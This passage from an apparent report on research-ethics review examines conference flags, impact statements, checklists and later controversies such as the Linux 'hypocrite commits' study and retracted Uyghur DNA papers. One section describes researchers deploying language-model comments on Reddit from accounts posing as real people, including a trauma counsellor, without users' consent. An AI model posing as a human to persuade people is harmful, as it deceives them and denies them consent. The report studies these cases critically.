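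Fichtl and colleagues tested AI reviewing more generally by having three models review 50 ICLR submissions and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*, then checking how many of the human reviewers' criticisms the models also made. For the ICLR papers, GPT-5 recovered 52 per cent of the weaknesses the human reviewers raised, while a single human reviewer recovered 27 per cent of those raised by the others. Much of the difference came from length, since GPT-5 listed a median of 36 points per review and humans listed 11. All three models were too generous, with mean scores of 6.8 to 7.9 compared with 4.3 from humans. These measures cover overall quality, so they don't show how often a model notices an ethical problem.

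False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed cases. Suppose 4 per cent of ICML's 2026 submissions had a problem worth reviewing, and a tool caught 80 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest (both accuracy figures are invented). It would correctly flag 789 papers and raise 1,184 false alarms. At 2.5 papers each, ICML would need almost 800 ethics reviewers to read them all. The tool would find many problems that people miss, but it would save the ethics reviewers no time unless the organisers accepted its results on the easy cases.

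A better first step might be to test such a tool on papers that ethics reviewers have already judged and on a random sample that nobody flagged. The conference would have to run the test, because NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions with AI tools it has not approved. Conferences have started to provide their own tools. In 2025, ICLR gave some of its reviewers automated comments on their draft reviews, and 27 per cent of those reviewers revised them. Similar comments could prompt reviewers who had ignored a paper's human subjects to check whether those subjects had given consent.

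### Judging research by its write-up

People and software reading a submission both have to rely on the authors' account of what they did. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers published in 2024 at the four leading computer security conferences and found that 839 did not discuss ethics at all. None of the four required such a discussion that year.

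| Security papers from 2024 | Total | Discussed ethics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research involving human subjects | 116 | 102 (88 per cent) |
| Other research | 1,038 | 213 (21 per cent) |
| All | 1,154 | 315 (27 per cent) |

Many of the 839 papers probably had few ethical issues to discuss. Most presented theory, proofs, system designs or methods of detecting vulnerabilities, and did not report a specific vulnerability or study people. But when a paper doesn't mention ethics, a reviewer can't tell whether its authors found no problem or never considered the question. Security tools can also help attackers, and a method of finding software flaws may help them even if the paper names no specific flaw.

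When authors wrote about ethics, they mostly covered matters with an established procedure. 257 papers mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities to the people affected. Only 159 papers, or 14 per cent, weighed risks against benefits, and 11 mentioned protecting vulnerable people. All but 17 of the human-subjects papers referred to an IRB or similar board. Board approval is useful evidence, but it can mislead reviewers. For example, one IRB decided that a study of the Linux kernel's volunteer developers did not involve human subjects.

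Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, among them reviewers, conference chairs and members of research ethics committees. One doubted that a reviewer could ever determine whether the authors had behaved ethically, but added, "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up." Another thought that failing to explain clearly why the research was ethical was itself an ethical problem. A third had rejected papers because their explanations lacked detail.

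This is a sensible way to work with limited information, but it partly tests how well the authors write. A careful team that sums up its precautions in one sentence may do worse than a careless team with a fluent ethics section. Reviewers can ask for more when the authors respond, if they know what to ask. The interviewees also said that they often discussed ethics at length with colleagues and dropped ideas they could not carry out acceptably. Little of that appears in the published papers, so newcomers can't learn it from them.

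Most of the interviewees had no formal training in ethics. They had learned from supervisors and colleagues, and many relied on instinct. As reviewers, they sometimes disagreed sharply. One complained that colleagues who insisted ethics is clear-cut would object to an attack on an American company's firewall but not to one on China's national firewall. Another had faced an objection that wrongly assumed students at the university in question shared rooms. The interviewees also disagreed about what to do with unethical research once it is finished. Some would reject it at once, some would publish it as a lesson, and some thought rejection came too late to help.

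Interviewees who had worked with research ethics committees mostly found them helpful, though one said that members sometimes lacked the knowledge to assess the papers they received. Many wanted a permanent body that researchers could consult while planning a study, but nobody knew who would staff or pay for it. The interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics, and the interviewers found them partly through their own professional contacts, so the average reviewer has probably thought about the subject less.

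### How well computer scientists foresee harm

Judging downstream harm takes foresight as well as information. In *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues asked 20 computer scientists at North American research universities how they approached this in their own work. All did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the public, and nine worked mainly in AI or related fields.

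All 20 researchers said that unintended consequences should be considered throughout a project, but they did so only when a grant application, an IRB or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said that they did not spend enough time on it, and four that they spent none. Yet 18 had seen their own research produce unintended effects. One changed research topic after Reddit users commenting on a video of the project raised problems that the researcher had never considered.

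Some of the 20 blamed the pressure to publish quickly, and many wanted guidelines for thinking through consequences. None had used existing aids such as card sets. Others thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their prototypes were too far from real use to matter. Several relied on someone else to notice problems. Doctoral students assumed their supervisors would notice them, while some professors believed students were well prepared because they had taken ethics courses. Some relied on the IRB, which does not assess effects on society.

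The interviews were about the participants' own research, but reviewers come from the same population. In ICML's survey, 72 per cent of reviewers had also submitted a paper to that conference. People who seldom consider the effects of their own projects, which they know thoroughly, are unlikely to do better with five papers by strangers. One interviewee told Do and colleagues that most reviewers don't seriously consider a paper's broader impacts when deciding whether to accept it. That is a single opinion from a small study, though it fits the low rates of flagging at NeurIPS.

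Reviewers do have one advantage over authors, because they have less reason to believe a project is harmless. In the interviews, outsiders, including users, people with disabilities and internet commenters, often spotted what the researchers had missed. A technical reviewer is an outsider to the project but usually not to the field, so the advantage is probably modest.

### Which subjects the ethics reviewers know

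Ethics reviewers are supposed to fill these gaps, but their expertise may not match the problems that come up. NeurIPS recruited its 105 ethics reviewers in 2021 before it knew what the technical reviewers would flag. The last column of the table is a new calculation of how many reviews each expert would have written if two experts in the subject had reviewed every paper flagged for it.

| Subject | Ethics reviewers with expertise | Papers flagged | Reviews per expert |
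| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 92 | 34 | 0.7 |
| Evaluation of data and algorithms | 43 | 22 | 1.0 |
| Responsible research practice | 45 | 30 | 1.3 |
| Potential applications and impact | 47 | 52 | 2.2 |
| Privacy and security | 34 | 51 | 3.0 |
| Research integrity | 24 | 47 | 3.9 |
| Legal compliance | 13 | 28 | 4.3 |

Nearly nine in ten of the ethics reviewers knew about bias, but only 13 knew about legal matters such as copyright and data protection. Ethics reviewers handled four or five papers each on average, so the 13 legal experts could just about have covered the 28 legal papers if they had reviewed nothing else. But most ethics reviewers had expertise in more than one subject, and a legal expert who was also needed for privacy cases would have run out of time.

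The figures for research integrity matter less, because the conference later decided that plagiarism did not belong in ethics review. The shortage of legal knowledge is more serious, because a mistake about a dataset's licence can expose the authors and the conference to a legal claim, and a specialist in fairness has no particular ability to spot such a mistake.

The expertise needed also changes from year to year. By 2023 bias had become the most common reason for flagging a paper at NeurIPS, so the 2021 group of ethics reviewers would have suited the 2023 conference better than the 2021 one. ACL advises its ethics chairs to recruit more people during the review if their group lacks the right expertise. But the ethics review lasts only two or three weeks, so chairs who needed a lawyer would have to find a willing one within days.

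## What authors write and what they change

Authors seldom change their research after a reviewer raises ethical concerns and the conference rejects the paper. Nishi and colleagues traced 446 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers to later public versions. In 76 of them (17 per cent), the authors had changed the methods or procedures that worried the reviewer. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording. Earlier researchers mostly studied only the wording, starting with the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020.

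### The statements of 2020

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers NeurIPS published that year and used software to measure their length and vocabulary. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

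In 185 papers (10 per cent), the authors declined to discuss any impact. How often they did so depended heavily on their subject.

| Subject area | Papers | Declined to discuss impact | Mean length, in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | 195 | 25 per cent | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24 per cent | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2 per cent | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1 per cent | 211 |

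NeurIPS had made the discussion optional for very theoretical papers, so it is mildly encouraging that three-quarters of the theorists wrote something. But the 10 per cent probably understates how many authors avoided the question. Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and checked only the 361 shorter ones by hand, so a 70-word paragraph on a method's technical merits would have counted.

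Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read statements in random order for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and sorted passages into themes. They stopped at 300 statements because new ones were adding little. Efficiency was the most common theme and came up in 90 statements. Bias came up in 72, robustness in 64 and privacy in 58. Authors mentioned the environment in 30, jobs in 19, and misinformation or other effects on the media in 18.

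Authors would claim efficiency and robustness in the main part of a paper anyway, and many did not say how these qualities would affect anyone outside the field. Some wrote almost entirely about benefits and put a short caveat at the end. One team noted that people might apply any reinforcement learning method to military activities and added, "Our work is no exception." In 72 of the 300 statements, the authors indicated who should act to prevent harm, such as companies, policymakers or other researchers. In another 22, they recommended a precaution without saying who should take it.

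Both studies covered only accepted papers. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite figures from the program chairs showing that about 9 per cent of submissions had no impact section, so the rejected papers may have had worse statements. Neither study could show whether writing a statement changed anyone's later research, because too little time had passed and many of the projects were already well advanced when NeurIPS announced the requirement.

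### How seriously authors took the task

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. More than 75 per cent of those 37 thought that the conference completely ignored the broader impact statements. Almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement.

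One respondent admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it." Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Some valued the exercise because it made them think about their work's effects. Ninety-two per cent said examples of good statements would have helped.

Abuhamad and Rheault recruited a small sample through social media and research mailing lists and did not compare it with NeurIPS authors in general. People with strong opinions probably answered more often. Still, the respondents understood their incentives fairly well. NeurIPS had said it would not reject a paper for a weak statement alone, and Ashurst and colleagues concluded that the process in many ways encouraged authors to do the minimum.

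### From a statement to a checklist item

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss their work's effects on society. The new checklist asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects, and they could answer "no" without risking rejection. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the 2020 statement had not. NeurIPS raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, but authors could use the extra page for another experiment.

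Most authors then stopped writing about impact. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the papers accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact" (*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, 2022). They found a statement in 768 papers, or 32.9 per cent. The median statement in the main text was 113 words long, down from just under 140 a year earlier.

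A keyword search can miss discussions that use other words. To check, Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no missed discussion. With so few papers checked, the miss rate could still be as high as about 22 per cent. Even at that rate, fewer than half of the accepted papers would have had a statement.

The checklist worked better when it asked for a specific fact. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) studied accepted NeurIPS papers whose authors collected data from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

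| Year | Papers using crowdworkers | Reported pay | Reported ethics board review | Reported consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 37 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | 34 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 2021 | 48 | 26 | 9 | 8 |

The 2021 checklist included questions about the hourly wage and, where applicable, IRB approval. The share of papers that reported pay rose from 12 to 54 per cent, but the share that reported an ethics review rose only from 18 to 19 per cent. One likely reason is that any team can look up what it paid and report it, while a team that never went to an IRB has no review to report. Reporting pay does not raise it, but it allows reviewers to object to low wages.

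Authors can still complete the checklist without discussing harm. By 2024 the question covered both positive and negative impacts, and the guidelines reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reserve the answer "NA" for work with no societal impact. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "NA" and explains that it discusses positive impacts but no negative ones. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) justifies its answer to the same question by describing the benchmark analysis, without mentioning an effect on anyone. Neither paper looks dangerous, and two examples can't show how common such answers are.

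In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want NeurIPS to reconsider its "long and tedious checklist", which they say makes ethics look like bureaucracy. They prefer a compulsory extra page, but their evidence suggests that the wording of the requirement matters as much as whether it is compulsory. The music conference ISMIR offered an optional page in 2024, and 37 of its 133 papers used it. Of those 37, 29 discussed a possible harm. Another music conference, NIME, requires a statement and got one in 49 of 50 papers on AI. NIME's instructions mention funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and few statements went much further.

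### Who authors think should prevent the harm

Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of the 768 statements from 2021. In 33, authors worried about malicious users, and in 41 they warned against using the method outside its intended setting or described forms of misuse. They discussed benefits in 84, although NeurIPS had asked about harm. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in only 26 statements (11 per cent), and in five (2 per cent) they had carried one out. One of those five teams was concerned about the energy used to train large models and had developed an algorithm that used less.

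Authors often left the problem to someone else, by telling practitioners to take care or calling for future work. A team working on clustering, the grouping of similar data, wrote that such methods can raise fairness and privacy problems but that its own paper should add none "beyond what is already known". Liu and colleagues do not say how often authors did each of these things.

Passing on responsibility is sometimes reasonable. A hospital that uses a clustering method on its patients knows far more about the risks than the people who proved the method's error bounds. But "take care" doesn't tell the hospital what to do. The authors could say, for example, which assumptions fail on small groups of patients and how to test for that. Liu and colleagues also suspect that when researchers write about harms outside their control, this may strengthen their belief that they are not responsible.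 This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

### What ethics reviewers asked for

The 2021 ethics reviews became public for all accepted papers, and for rejected papers whose authors agreed. Liu and colleagues read all 96 of these reviews, which covered 50 papers.

| Request | Reviews | Share of the 96 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add material | 64 | 67 per cent |
| Identify or discuss a problem | 49 | 51 per cent |
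| Take or discuss steps to reduce the harm | 26 | 27 per cent |
| Remove material | 6 | 6 per cent |

Ethics reviewers, who could make several requests in one review, asked for additions about ten times as often as removals. Authors could meet even some of the requests to reduce harm by writing a longer discussion. One of the rare requests for removal concerned experiments that predicted whether people were attractive, and another concerned the withdrawn Tiny Images dataset. The researchers who had used the dataset agreed to replace it and explained that they had chosen it "simply because" an earlier paper had used it.

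In 14 reviews, the ethics reviewer said the concern affected a whole subfield, and sometimes gave this as a reason to accept the paper. One reviewer wrote that a single set of authors should not have to answer for the use of two huge image collections. This reasoning is fair to the authors, but it does not change the subfield's practice.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews (58 per cent), and every time they were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. NeurIPS counted 140 replies to 452 ethics reviews that year, which leaves about 84 replies to the 356 reviews of rejected or withdrawn papers (24 per cent). Some authors had probably withdrawn before the ethics review arrived. The gap is also consistent with authors replying mainly when it might help them get published. Liu and colleagues analysed the replies but did not check whether the promised changes appeared in the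 final papers.

### Following 446 papers to their next version

Nishi and colleagues wanted to know what authors do once the original reviewers can no longer influence them. They used ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

The dataset covers 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews. Of these submissions, 2,498 had an ethics flag, though the 2021 data had no public flags. The yearly count rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, partly because the conference grew. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

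Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors before resubmitting it, so matching titles was not enough to find the later version. Nishi and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, for combinations of titles, surnames and key terms. The search returned 6,618 candidates, which they narrowed to 601 by similarity. They then read all 601 pairs and kept 446 as matches.

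For each pair, the coders found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. Suppose a reviewer had flagged the mood-reading model because the call-centre workers never agreed to the recordings. If the next version did not address consent, the coders would record no observable change. Adding a sentence about the missing consent would count as a mainly rhetorical change. Asking the workers for consent would be a change in procedure, and training the model on different data would be a change in method.

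| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing observable that related to the concern | 217 | 48.7 per cent |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3 per cent |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8 per cent |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1 per cent |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1 per cent |

The 76 papers in the last three rows include some substantial improvements. Authors removed information that identified people, restricted access to data, added safety tests, or introduced consent or IRB review.

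Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their standards consistent. They do not report how often they agreed. Agreement matters most for telling changes in wording from changes in procedure, because a new sentence about consent in a revised paper may describe something its researchers have just done or something they did from the start and forgot to mention.

### Why the research stayed the same

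Comparing two versions of a paper shows what changed but not why. Nishi and colleagues therefore read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover a range of concerns and outcomes. When reviewers could still raise their scores, authors answered ethical criticism at length and sometimes conceded part of it. Some of those concessions were missing from the later version. Nishi and colleagues do not give a count, so it is hard to say how common this was.

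The histories also suggest a less cynical explanation. Usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, and in at least one case the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while those who did not flag it gave it a 4 or 5. Authors who want their paper accepted next time would sensibly start with the complaints of the reviewers who gave it low scores.

Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to be interviewed, and three accepted. One described the next version of their paper as "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics. This researcher also complained that reviewers kept objecting to text the team had already revised. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, and saw reviewing as closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

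The remaining interviewee is harder to classify. This researcher accepted several of the concerns but considered the main criticism "really about my presentation". The team cut the disputed part and rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, but it also recruited 5,000 people to annotate the data again, which goes beyond presentation. Three interviews are too few to show what most authors think, but this one shows that authors and coders may disagree about what counts as changing the research.

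### How reliable is the 17 per cent?

Nishi and colleagues found later versions of only 24 per cent of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. The search probably missed later versions of some of the other 1,411. Others had little time to reappear, since 44 per cent of all the flags came from 2026 and the study came out in September of that year. Some authors may also have dropped a project because of the flag. If that happened to one in ten of the missing papers, the flags would have altered or stopped 217 of 587 projects, or 37 per cent. The one in ten is a made-up figure, and authors more often give up because of low scores, but any estimate of how often flags change research depends heavily on the missing papers.

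The 17 per cent figure also leaves out accepted papers. About 640 flagged submissions were neither rejected nor withdrawn, and reviewers have the most influence over papers like these. In 2023, for example, ICLR accepted five papers on the condition that their authors satisfy the ethics committee. The figure therefore describes the cases in which authors had the least reason to comply.

Many of these authors also never received an ethics review. In 2023, for example, ICLR gave low-scoring papers lower priority for ethics review. Most authors whose papers were rejected probably received only a flag from one technical reviewer, a few sentences long. Nishi and colleagues measured what happens after such a flag, and a full review with specific advice might achieve more.

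Some flags concern integrity offences, which do not call for any change in the research. For example, a team that submitted a paper twice should withdraw one copy. Other flags are mistaken. The table shows what would follow if 35 per cent of the flags in the ICLR sample were mistaken, as may have been the case at NeurIPS in 2021, and authors had ignored all the mistaken ones.

| What the authors changed | All 446 papers | Without 156 mistaken flags |
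| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing relevant | 217 (49 per cent) | 61 (21 per cent) |
| Mainly the wording | 153 (34 per cent) | 153 (53 per cent) |
| Methods or procedures | 76 (17 per cent) | 76 (26 per cent) |

This is the most favourable way to treat the mistaken flags, because some authors surely revised a paper in response to one. Adding the invented figure for abandoned projects would bring the share of research that was changed or stopped to about half.

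Without a comparison group, flags can appear to cause more changes than they do. Researchers often add tests and change their data between versions even when nobody has raised ethics, so some of the 76 teams would have made the same changes without a flag. To estimate how many, someone could use ICLR's public archive to find rejected papers on similar subjects with similar scores but no flag, and count how often their authors added consent procedures or removed identifying data. Until then, the 76 papers show that changes sometimes accompany flags, but not how many changes the flags caused.

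### When new wording is enough

Nishi and colleagues accept that a rewrite can improve a paper, but they don't count it as a change in the research. For some concerns, a rewrite is all a reviewer should want. If a team obtained consent and forgot to say so, adding one sentence solves the problem. If a team tested its model on only one group of people and claims it is fair, it can run more tests or withdraw the claim. Either would stop readers from relying on something unproven. Researchers who develop a general method often can't do much about distant misuse except describe it.

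A useful test is whether the change helps the people at risk, since the same amount of text can address one concern adequately and evade another. Admitting that the call-centre workers never consented does nothing for them while their recordings remain in a public dataset. A warning that the model misjudges the mood of people with certain accents might protect a worker if the employer reads it and takes it seriously.

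By this standard, the 153 papers with new wording can't all count as failures. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS asked for steps to reduce harm in only 27 per cent of the reviews that Liu and colleagues read. If ICLR's technical reviewers asked for such steps about as rarely, changes in 17 per cent of papers would look much closer to what reviewers requested. The 217 papers with no relevant change are harder to defend, because making no change in response to a flag is reasonable only if the flag was mistaken or the original paper had already dealt with the concern.

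Nishi and colleagues compared each paper with the reviewer's concern. Comparing it with what the reviewer asked for would be fairer to the authors and would also show how often reviewers asked for too little.

### Telling the next conference about a flag

When a paper flagged at one conference is submitted to another, the second committee seldom raises the same concern, so authors who ignore it will probably not hear it again. Nishi and colleagues therefore want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially. An ethics reviewer would assess the concern afresh, and the new conference could reach a different verdict.

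Disclosure would take authors only a few minutes, but it would add much more work for ethics reviewers. At the overall rate in the study, about 820 of ICLR's 1,100 flagged papers from 2026 would not have been accepted. If a quarter of them went to another conference, that conference would have about 200 extra papers to review for ethics. ICML's ethics reviewers could have handled about 280 in total in 2026.

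Many of those reviews would also be wasted on mistaken flags, which authors would have to keep answering. Conferences could avoid most of this by requiring disclosure only if an ethics reviewer or a chair had confirmed the concern. They would then have to check flags on papers about to be rejected, which ICLR has tended to check last.

Authors could also keep quiet about an earlier flag. A conference can look up ICLR's public reviews, but it can't see most rejected papers from NeurIPS or ICML unless those conferences share their records. Even with public reviews, Nishi and colleagues had to read hundreds of pairs of papers to be sure which ones matched. Software could suggest matches, and random checks with a real penalty for hiding a flag might deter most authors.

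Disclosure would probably help most with problems that authors can still fix easily, such as usernames left in a dataset. It would help less if a team had to collect all its data again. Conferences could measure the effect by requiring disclosure for a random half of the papers that ICLR flags and rejects. With 820 such papers, a quarter of them traceable, each group would have about 100 traceable papers. That is enough to detect a doubling of the 17 per cent, but a smaller improvement could easily go unnoticed.

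## Scrutiny after publication

Conference reviewers see a paper for a few weeks, while critics can examine it for years after it appears. These critics include people conferences wouldn't think to recruit as reviewers, such as the subjects of the experiment. In several well-known cases, critics found serious problems in work that reviewers had passed. When journals and conferences acted on the complaints, they took between three months and three years.

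### The Linux kernel study

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to show how someone could sneak security flaws into open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. They studied "hypocrite commits", small patches that seem to fix one bug but create another. According to a timeline quoted by Machek (2021) in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, they sent patches under false names in August 2020 to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The developers did not know they were part of an experiment.

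Wu and Lu submitted the paper to IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, whose program chairs later described the review in unusual detail. According to IEEE S&P (2021), all four reviewers recommended acceptance, and their scores put the paper in the top 5 per cent of submissions. One reviewer briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. Because the reviews were so positive, the committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting, where someone might have returned to the ethics.

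Outsiders objected in November 2020, as soon as the authors posted the abstract on Twitter. In a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two others asked the conference to reconsider. They had spoken to members of the kernel's core team, who seemed unaware of the study. They also warned that automated systems might copy a faulty patch into other versions of the kernel without copying the later repair.

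The program chairs asked the authors to consult their university's IRB, although the experiment was already over. The IRB decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. When the committee read the IRB documents months later, it concluded that the authors had told the IRB too little about the experiment. The chairs also called their request a mistake, because researchers should get an IRB decision before they start an experiment.

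An unrelated project by the same group brought the paper back to public attention in April 2021. The heads of the University of Minnesota's computer science department wrote in the *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), dated April 21, that they had learned the details of the research that day. The kernel's developers had already banned the university from contributing, and the department suspended the research. On April 26, five months after the first objections, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, writing that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others treat it as a model.

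This time the whole committee investigated, exchanging more than 170 recorded comments. It found that the study had not followed the Menlo Report, the standard American guidance on ethics in computing research, and that the researchers could have learned as much from a controlled experiment on a simulated project, with far less risk. The ethical complaint also led the committee to discover that the scientific evidence was weak, which its four reviewers had missed. Of the five patches, one was unrelated and sent by accident, and one was a valid repair that the developers accepted. The developers rejected the three faulty patches, but not necessarily because they had spotted the bugs.

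The developers bore most of the burden. The kernel's advisory board had to re-review 435 contributions linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Sharma reported that more than 80 developers were called on to help, in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. If each contribution needed half an hour, which is only a guess, the work took nearly 220 hours, while the peer reviewers could have discussed their colleague's comment in one hour.

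### Papers on Uyghur and Tibetan faces and DNA

Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at the University of Leuven in Belgium, has spent years asking journals to retract studies of the faces and DNA of Chinese minorities. Many are of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, where the authorities have interned or forced into labour an estimated one million members of minorities. Chinese police use DNA databases and facial recognition to monitor them. Moreau doubts that people in that position can freely refuse to take part in research, especially when police officers are among the authors.

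The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP (2024) credited Moreau's campaign with 30 retractions between 2019 and March 2024. Eighteen of them came from a single journal, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, although Hawkins (2024) counted 17 in *Genetics journal retracts 17 papers from China due to human rights concerns*. Moreau's group had complained about more than a hundred papers, and at least 70 were still under investigation after more than two years.

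| Work | Outcome | Time from complaint to outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 papers in *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* | Retracted in February 2024 | 35 months |
| DNA study in *Human Genetics* | Retracted in December 2021 | About two years |
| Face recognition paper from the publisher Wiley | Note of concern in September 2020 | 9 to 20 months |
| Study of Uyghur subjects in *BMC Public Health* | Retracted | Four months |
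| Study of Tibetans' blood samples in *PLOS ONE* | Retracted | Three months |

The dates come from several accounts, including Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent*, The Intercept (2021) on the *Human Genetics* paper, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal*. The two quickest retractions suggest that much of the delay in the other cases was avoidable.

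The slowest case began with an automated search that Moreau runs for papers on sensitive subjects. He wrote to the journal's editor in March 2021 and got a reply the next day promising to look into the matter, then heard nothing for months. In June he wrote to the whole editorial board. The Intercept's *Mass Resignations at Scientific Journal Over Ethically Fraught China Genetics Papers* (2021) reports that several members had not known their journal had published such work, and that eight of the 25 resigned. The journal eventually retracted the papers, citing inconsistencies between the consent documents and the research reported.

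Moreau could see patterns across papers that a reviewer of one manuscript could not. The journal had published only two forensic genetics studies from outside China since its founding in 2013, which suggested to him that authors had chosen it as an easy place to publish. He also found that more than 20 per cent of Chinese research on forensic population genetics from 2011 to 2018 focused on Uyghurs, who make up less than 1 per cent of China's population. Some clues were visible in individual papers, such as a co-author from the Tibetan police. Technical reviewers at NeurIPS would not see that clue, because they receive papers without the authors' names.

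The ethics statement that reviewers read may also be untrue. Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020) quotes a notice in which the publisher said that the team had never obtained approval from its ethics committee, contrary to the article's ethics statement. Reviewers could not have discovered this by reading the article carefully, because someone had to ask the authors for the documents.

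The face recognition paper shows that publishers can treat the same data differently. Its authors photographed hundreds of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students at a Chinese university and wrote that the technology had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security", as Needham reported for Reuters. Curtin University in Australia, where one of them worked, found that he should have sought ethics approval. It asked Wiley "multiple times" to retract the paper, according to Ross in *Chinese facial recognition scholar ‘ignored questions, went home’*. Wiley replied that the work contributed to the literature linking AI with physical anthropology, and by August 2021 had only attached a note of concern. Another journal, *IEEE Access*, retracted a different paper based on the same photographs.

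Journals blame the delays on the complexity of the cases, which is partly fair. A publisher quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns* rejected a boycott of one country's research in favour of assessing each paper on its merits. This is fairer to the authors, but it means collecting consent forms from dozens of teams. Some editors also disagree with Moreau. The publisher MDPI examined seven of the papers he questioned and found no ethical flaws. Dennis McNevin, a co-author of another disputed paper, pointed out that police often help with forensic genetics.

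Publishers may have business reasons for caution too. The editor of another Wiley journal, *Annals of Human Genetics*, resigned in 2020 after the company declined to publish a letter he had co-written proposing a boycott. He told *The Guardian* that senior managers had said the letter could cause problems for Wiley's office in China.

### Predicting criminality from a photograph

In 2020 the *Journal of Big Data* published Hashemi and Hall's *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, which used deep learning to predict criminality from people's faces. Other scientists criticised its methods, and Hashemi and Hall retracted it the same year. The only reason they gave in their notice, *Retraction to*, was that they had not asked their ethics committee for approval before using human biometric data.

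Retracting the paper for that reason did not settle the main dispute. In its notice, the journal took no position on whether the model worked, or on what might happen to an innocent person whose face it classified as criminal. A team that had completed the right forms could have published the same claims without giving the journal that reason to retract them.

The minority-recognition retractions have the same limit. Moreau worries mainly about downstream harm, and he considers the journals' focus on consent too narrow when the authorities persecuting a minority help researchers study that minority. But an editor can check a consent form far more easily than a prediction about police surveillance. Critics who want a retraction therefore do best to look for a problem with how the research was conducted, even if that isn't what troubles them most.

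### The Reddit experiment

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, to measure how persuasive the comments were. The accounts posed as real people, one of them as a trauma counsellor, and the forum's users did not know this. These users objected before the researchers had published anything in a journal. Sri Ramulu and colleagues mention the study as an example of ethically ambiguous research that has drawn attention to the lack of consent.

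A university ethics committee had considered the project beforehand. The researchers told the forum's moderators about it only after they had finished posting. The moderators complained to the university, which issued a warning but thought blocking publication would be disproportionate. On April 26, 2025, the moderators told the forum's users about the project, and after a public outcry the researchers decided not to publish.

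The moderators got a result within weeks, partly because the researchers still needed the public to accept their paper. By then, users had already spent months arguing with invented people. Dropping the paper denied the researchers the benefits of publishing it, but it also left other scientists unable to properly examine the study for which users had been deceived.

### What happens to a retired dataset

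A dataset is harder to withdraw than a paper because other researchers download it and build on it. In 2014 a team at Duke University filmed students walking between classes and released more than 14 hours of video from eight cameras as Duke MTMC (multi-target, multi-camera). *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) reports that about 2,000 people appear in the video, some entering the university chapel. Researchers used the footage mainly for person re-identification, recognising the same pedestrian on different cameras.

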